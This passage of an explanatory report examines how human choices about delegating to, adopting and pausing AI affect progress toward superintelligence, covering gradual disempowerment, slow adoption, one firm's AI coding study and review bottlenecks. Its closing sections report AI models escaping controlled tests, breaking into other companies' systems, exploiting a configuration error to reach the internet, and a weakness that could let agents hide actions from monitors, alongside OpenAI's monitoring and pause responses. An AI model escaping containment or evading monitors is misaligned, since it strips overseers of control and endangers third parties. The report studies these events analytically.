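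A loss in one skill does not imply a loss in others. A doctor who searches a screen less carefully has not necessarily become worse at mathematics, or even at choosing a treatment. Testing a claim about general human ability would require measuring several unrelated skills in the same people, including any they had gained, and comparing the results with those of similar people who used AI less. Such people may soon be hard to find in rich countries. Terziyan and colleagues, who expect a decline, concede that only long-term observation can confirm or refute it.

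The evidence so far supports a narrower claim, that people who let AI supply the answers can learn less, and that experts who get used to its help may do worse for a time when it is switched off. The best evidence of harm comes from studies of students over a few sessions and doctors over a few months. This justifies a hospital testing whether its doctors can still work unaided, but it is far too little evidence to treat falling human intelligence as an established part of how superintelligence will arise.

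## Observed human decisions on delegation, adoption and restraint

People decide how much work to give AI systems, how much to spend on better ones and when to stop. These decisions affect the self-improvement loop, because AI can do only the research that a laboratory lets it do. They could also transfer power from people to machines without any intelligence explosion.

### How people could lose power gradually

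Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control of their own institutions while AI improves at an ordinary pace. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People influence these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because institutions depend on human work and cooperation.
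3. If AI replaces that work, institutions need people less, and both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. A loss of influence in one area causes losses in others, for example when rich companies shape the law.
6. Eventually people can't direct resources or events, and may even struggle to meet their basic needs.

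The economic part of the argument is that companies make what people want largely because people earn wages and spend them. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income pays for labour, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. If AI did most of the work, people would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to serve them.

Governments likewise depend on taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can withhold money or refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which are funded largely by income such as oil revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens. A government that taxed AI companies and used AI for policing would be in a similar position. This comparison is some of their best evidence because it involves real governments that need their people less. But the effect isn't automatic. Norway was already a democracy when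 it found oil and has remained one.

Harmful ideas have so far had a natural limit, because an ideology that destroyed its followers lost the people who spread it. AI systems could keep such an ideology going without followers.

Competition gives institutions a reason to hand over decisions to AI even if nobody wants the final result. Suppose two companies start at the same size. One requires humans to approve its decisions and grows by 10 percent a year, while the other lets AI decide and grows by 20 percent. After ten years the cautious company has 30 percent of their combined business, and after twenty years it has 15 percent. AI would then control most of the business, although neither company had changed its policy. The example assumes that delegation makes a company grow faster, which depends on how good the AI's decisions are.

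Governments could tax AI and share the proceeds, but Kulveit and colleagues think this would not solve the problem, because people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes such dangers as systemic, meaning they can arise even if no single AI system behaves badly.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires AI that can replace people in nearly every kind of work, but it doesn't require accelerating growth in machine intelligence. People would keep much of their influence if progress stalled well below that level, and could lose it much faster if an intelligence explosion occurred. The researchers support their argument with history and economic reasoning, not with measurements of declining human influence. They suggest tracking measures such as AI's share of national income and the share of major corporate decisions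 that AI makes.

### Who would lose power

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, argues that the most convincing versions of the disempowerment story end with a few people holding most of the power. If wages disappear, income still goes to people, specifically those who own the companies, land and computers. These owners could have AI invest their money, and governments could tax any income AI systems earned for themselves.

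According to these notes, everyone would lose power only if AI were misaligned (did not do what people wanted) or if the few people in charge failed to coordinate. The critic guesses, without a calculation, that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

The objection weakens the claim that all people would lose power, but it gives little reassurance to people who live on wages. It also depends on owners keeping control of what they own. In Britain, officials collect taxes in the king's name, but the king doesn't decide how to spend the money. A future owner might have as little say over an AI-run company. The comparison is limited because English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, not by quietly delegating it.

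The critic also thinks that delegation could be good for people, because aligned AI might be more competent and less selfish than human leaders. In that case, refusing to hand over decisions would be a mistake. Whether this is right depends on whose wishes the AI follows. An AI system that serves a company could help it lobby against the public interest. Kulveit and colleagues expect institutions to drift away from human interests even if every system does what its operator asks.

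A gradual process should leave people time to respond, and they could use AI to help them. One of the paper's authors addressed this in an online discussion, *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, claiming that even if everyone had a perfectly loyal AI representative, they might still fail to solve collective action problems, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. For example, states in an arms race might use AI diplomats to reach a settlement, or the diplomats might become so good at making binding threats that no settlement was possible. The author is unsure which would happen, and says the disagreement depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes more intelligent together. There is no direct evidence on that yet.

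In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds that gradual scenarios treat technology as the main force in history and include only the feedback that makes matters worse. He says they leave out people who see what is happening, organise and fight back. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which inventors open a door but people still choose whether to walk through it.

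This is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss strikes, protests and regulation and give reasons why AI would weaken each of them. But Jedlička is right that they mostly expect opposition to fade, when it might grow as more people lose their jobs. He makes the same complaint about Ishizaki and Sugiyama's model of recursive self-improvement, which assumes "no external disruptions" apart from limited resources.

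Jedlička also thinks that people could cause a break in history before any machine does, which he calls a "social singularity". People who expected a technological singularity might set off political conflict that changed the course of AI development, just as a sound bank can fail if enough customers expect it to and withdraw their money. He offers his historical examples only as illustrations, so they show that resistance is possible but not how strong it would be.

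### Why adoption may take decades

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society much more slowly. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, quoted in *Lab vs. Life*, they write that AI's major effects will be "slow (on the timescale of decades)".

*AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of a technology from its use in products and from the spread of those products. Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, illustrates this with law firms. A company creates a better language model, someone builds it into a legal research tool, and then law firms have to decide to use the tool. Each stage has its own timescale. In slides on the essay, Narayanan adds that tests of a model don't show whether products based on it are useful.

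*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that because benefits and risks arise when organisations deploy AI, people have many opportunities to shape the results and can worry less about how fast the technology improves. The guide applies this argument even to AI that improves itself.

Slow adoption would limit the economic part of the feedback loop, because AI developers would earn less from customers. But adoption by law firms and hospitals has much less effect on the part of the loop inside AI laboratories, whose staff build the tools and can use them immediately. By Anthropic's own rating, its staff let Claude lead far more of their research within six months.

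A recent incident also contradicts the claim that risks arise at deployment. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a controlled test and broke into other companies' systems. The harm happened during testing, before any customer could decide whether to adopt the models for that kind of work.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to Narayanan and Kapoor, notes that they consider superintelligence, as usually described, an incoherent idea. They also say that their account of how people and AI will divide up work doesn't apply to superintelligence. Their argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that ordinary AI will transform the economy within a few years, but it doesn't rule out laboratories building something far more capable in that time.

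### A company that tried to double its output

The best evidence in this section on how long adoption takes comes from one software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a firm whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that its engineers should use AI to double their output within a year. The measure of output was pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of changes to a program that a developer submits for others to check before the changes become part of the product.

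The data covered 802 developers and about 196,000 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. For most of the analysis, He and colleagues used the 564 developers who were active in at least three months. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI. Developers whose AI use hadn't changed served as a comparison group, to account for other changes at the company.

Monthly output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, an increase of 109 percent, but not all of that was due to AI. After removing changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues estimate that AI raised output by 46 percent. This estimate is uncertain, because two methods that compared AI users only with colleagues who hadn't yet started using AI gave smaller average gains of 14 and 18 percent, either of which could be due to chance.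 He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

The announcement itself made little difference. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer began to use AI and kept rising with further use, roughly doubling after nine months. Developers may have got better at using the tools, but the tools also improved over the same period, and the study couldn't separate the two explanations. The gain was 44 percent in code repositories started since 2022 but only about 12 percent in older ones, and that smaller gain might be due to chance.

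He and colleagues looked for signs that developers had gamed the target. Splitting work into smaller pieces would have shrunk the typical pull request, but the median size grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase. These findings do not establish that the additional code was useful. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent.

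The company was unusually keen on AI and did not limit its developers' use of it, so He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry. It still needed ten months, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that organisations adapt slowly. But ten months is much shorter than decades, and by the end most of the company's pull requests were labelled as AI-written.

### Human review as a bottleneck that people can remove

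Developers at the company soon produced more code than their colleagues could check. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The company responded mainly by letting software do more of the checking:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | about 39% | about 21% |
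| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were later about 310. The number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99. People commented on more pull requests than before, about 65 instead of 39, but they couldn't keep up with the total. If the company had kept the old share of human reviews and workload per reviewer, its output could have grown only 1.5-fold.

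Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes later, and AI-written changes were no more likely to lead to quick repairs. This is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. He and colleagues warn that such measures miss hidden defects and hard-to-maintain code, which may take years to cause trouble.

In an AI laboratory, human review would limit the speed of self-improvement like any other step that AI can't speed up. But the laboratory can remove this limit by dropping the requirement for review, whereas it can't shorten a physical process by changing a rule. Slow human review is therefore weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than a fixed training time would be. Dropping review would also increase the risk that mistakes in one AI system pass unnoticed into the next.

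Some open-source software projects have restricted the use of AI. Anyone can read these projects' code and propose changes, and volunteers run many of them. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research linking AI-written contributions to greater pressure on reviewers. Several projects now allow AI help only if contributors disclose it and a person takes responsibility for the result. Projects with such policies have more disclosure and more extensive discussion during review, though the policies may not be the cause.

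*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that many AI-written pull requests still get no review. A study of 278,790 review conversations found 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. At their own company, He and colleagues found no increase in rounds, but AI-written changes drew more comments and took about 20 percent longer to pass after the first human review. The effort of checking AI's work seems to depend on the organisation as well as the code.

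### Spending on AI

Investors and customers decide how fast AI developers can buy chips and hire researchers. A loss of confidence could therefore slow the self-improvement loop even if the technology kept improving.

He and colleagues recorded in detail one company's decision to spend more on its main AI coding tool. Between July 2025 and April 2026, its monthly spending on the tool rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer. Output per developer rose only about 1.7-fold, so the company spent more than ten times as much on the tool for each pull request. This may still have been a good bargain, since $856 is small compared with an engineer's monthly salary. The AI developer can use the income to pay for its next model.

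Jedlička's example of the bank also applies to investment. Investors who expect very powerful AI pay for the computing power that makes it more likely. If they stop expecting it, they withdraw their money and progress slows. Jedlička adds that governments support the industry for military reasons, which could keep it funded after private investors lose interest. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar effect on people's skills. If employers and students expect AI to take over a job, they have less reason to train for it, which leaves fewer capable people to compete with AI. Neither paper measures how strong these effects are.

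Competition can also discourage companies from stopping, because one that delays its next model may lose customers and investors to a rival. Kulveit and colleagues expect rules that restrict AI to be harder to maintain the more they reduce profits, and think such rules will need international agreement to last. Grey and Segerie list race dynamics among the conditions that make all AI risks worse, because racing pushes developers to release systems before testing them properly.

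### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Despite this competition, OpenAI paused some of its own work twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, attributes the first pause to the July break-in and to early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at attacking computer systems.

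OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, and many other tasks involving Astra also waited for stronger security. Smaller training runs and tests continued. The company wrote that the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

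The second pause followed an incident in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its restricted environments. The agents found several, including previously unknown software flaws. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed training on 1 October. It disclosed this on 23 October.

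The pauses lasted 25 days in total, so their direct effect on the pace of progress can only have been small. If AI capability doubles every four months, stopping all progress for that long would leave it about 13 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, and OpenAI stopped only part of its work. A pause of this length delays the growth curve by a few weeks without changing its shape.

The new safeguards are more lasting, but they also take only a modest amount of computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors, so monitoring would use about 17 percent of a fixed supply. If the supply grew four- or fivefold a year, as computing power for training has done, the work would regain what it lost to monitoring in six or seven weeks.

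OpenAI also delegated more to AI as part of slowing down. Automated systems now investigate suspicious behaviour and alert staff, who are expected to stop the activity unless they can rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. The company expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. This may be the only way to watch so many agents at once, but people's ability to stop AI in an emergency will then depend partly on other AI systems working properly.

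Outsiders could confirm only part of what OpenAI reported. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

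These events show that a leading company can interrupt the training of its best models, even when doing so is expensive, but they are much weaker evidence that companies will do so in time. The first pause followed a break-in at other companies, and the second followed an escape that turned out to be limited. OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to continue. Two pauses at one company can't show how often developers see a warning and carry on, because they have little reason to publicise those decisions.

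Both pauses also depended on something going visibly wrong, which might never happen in gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues think the economy could grow quickly and public services could improve while people lost their influence over both, in which case few people would see a reason to stop.
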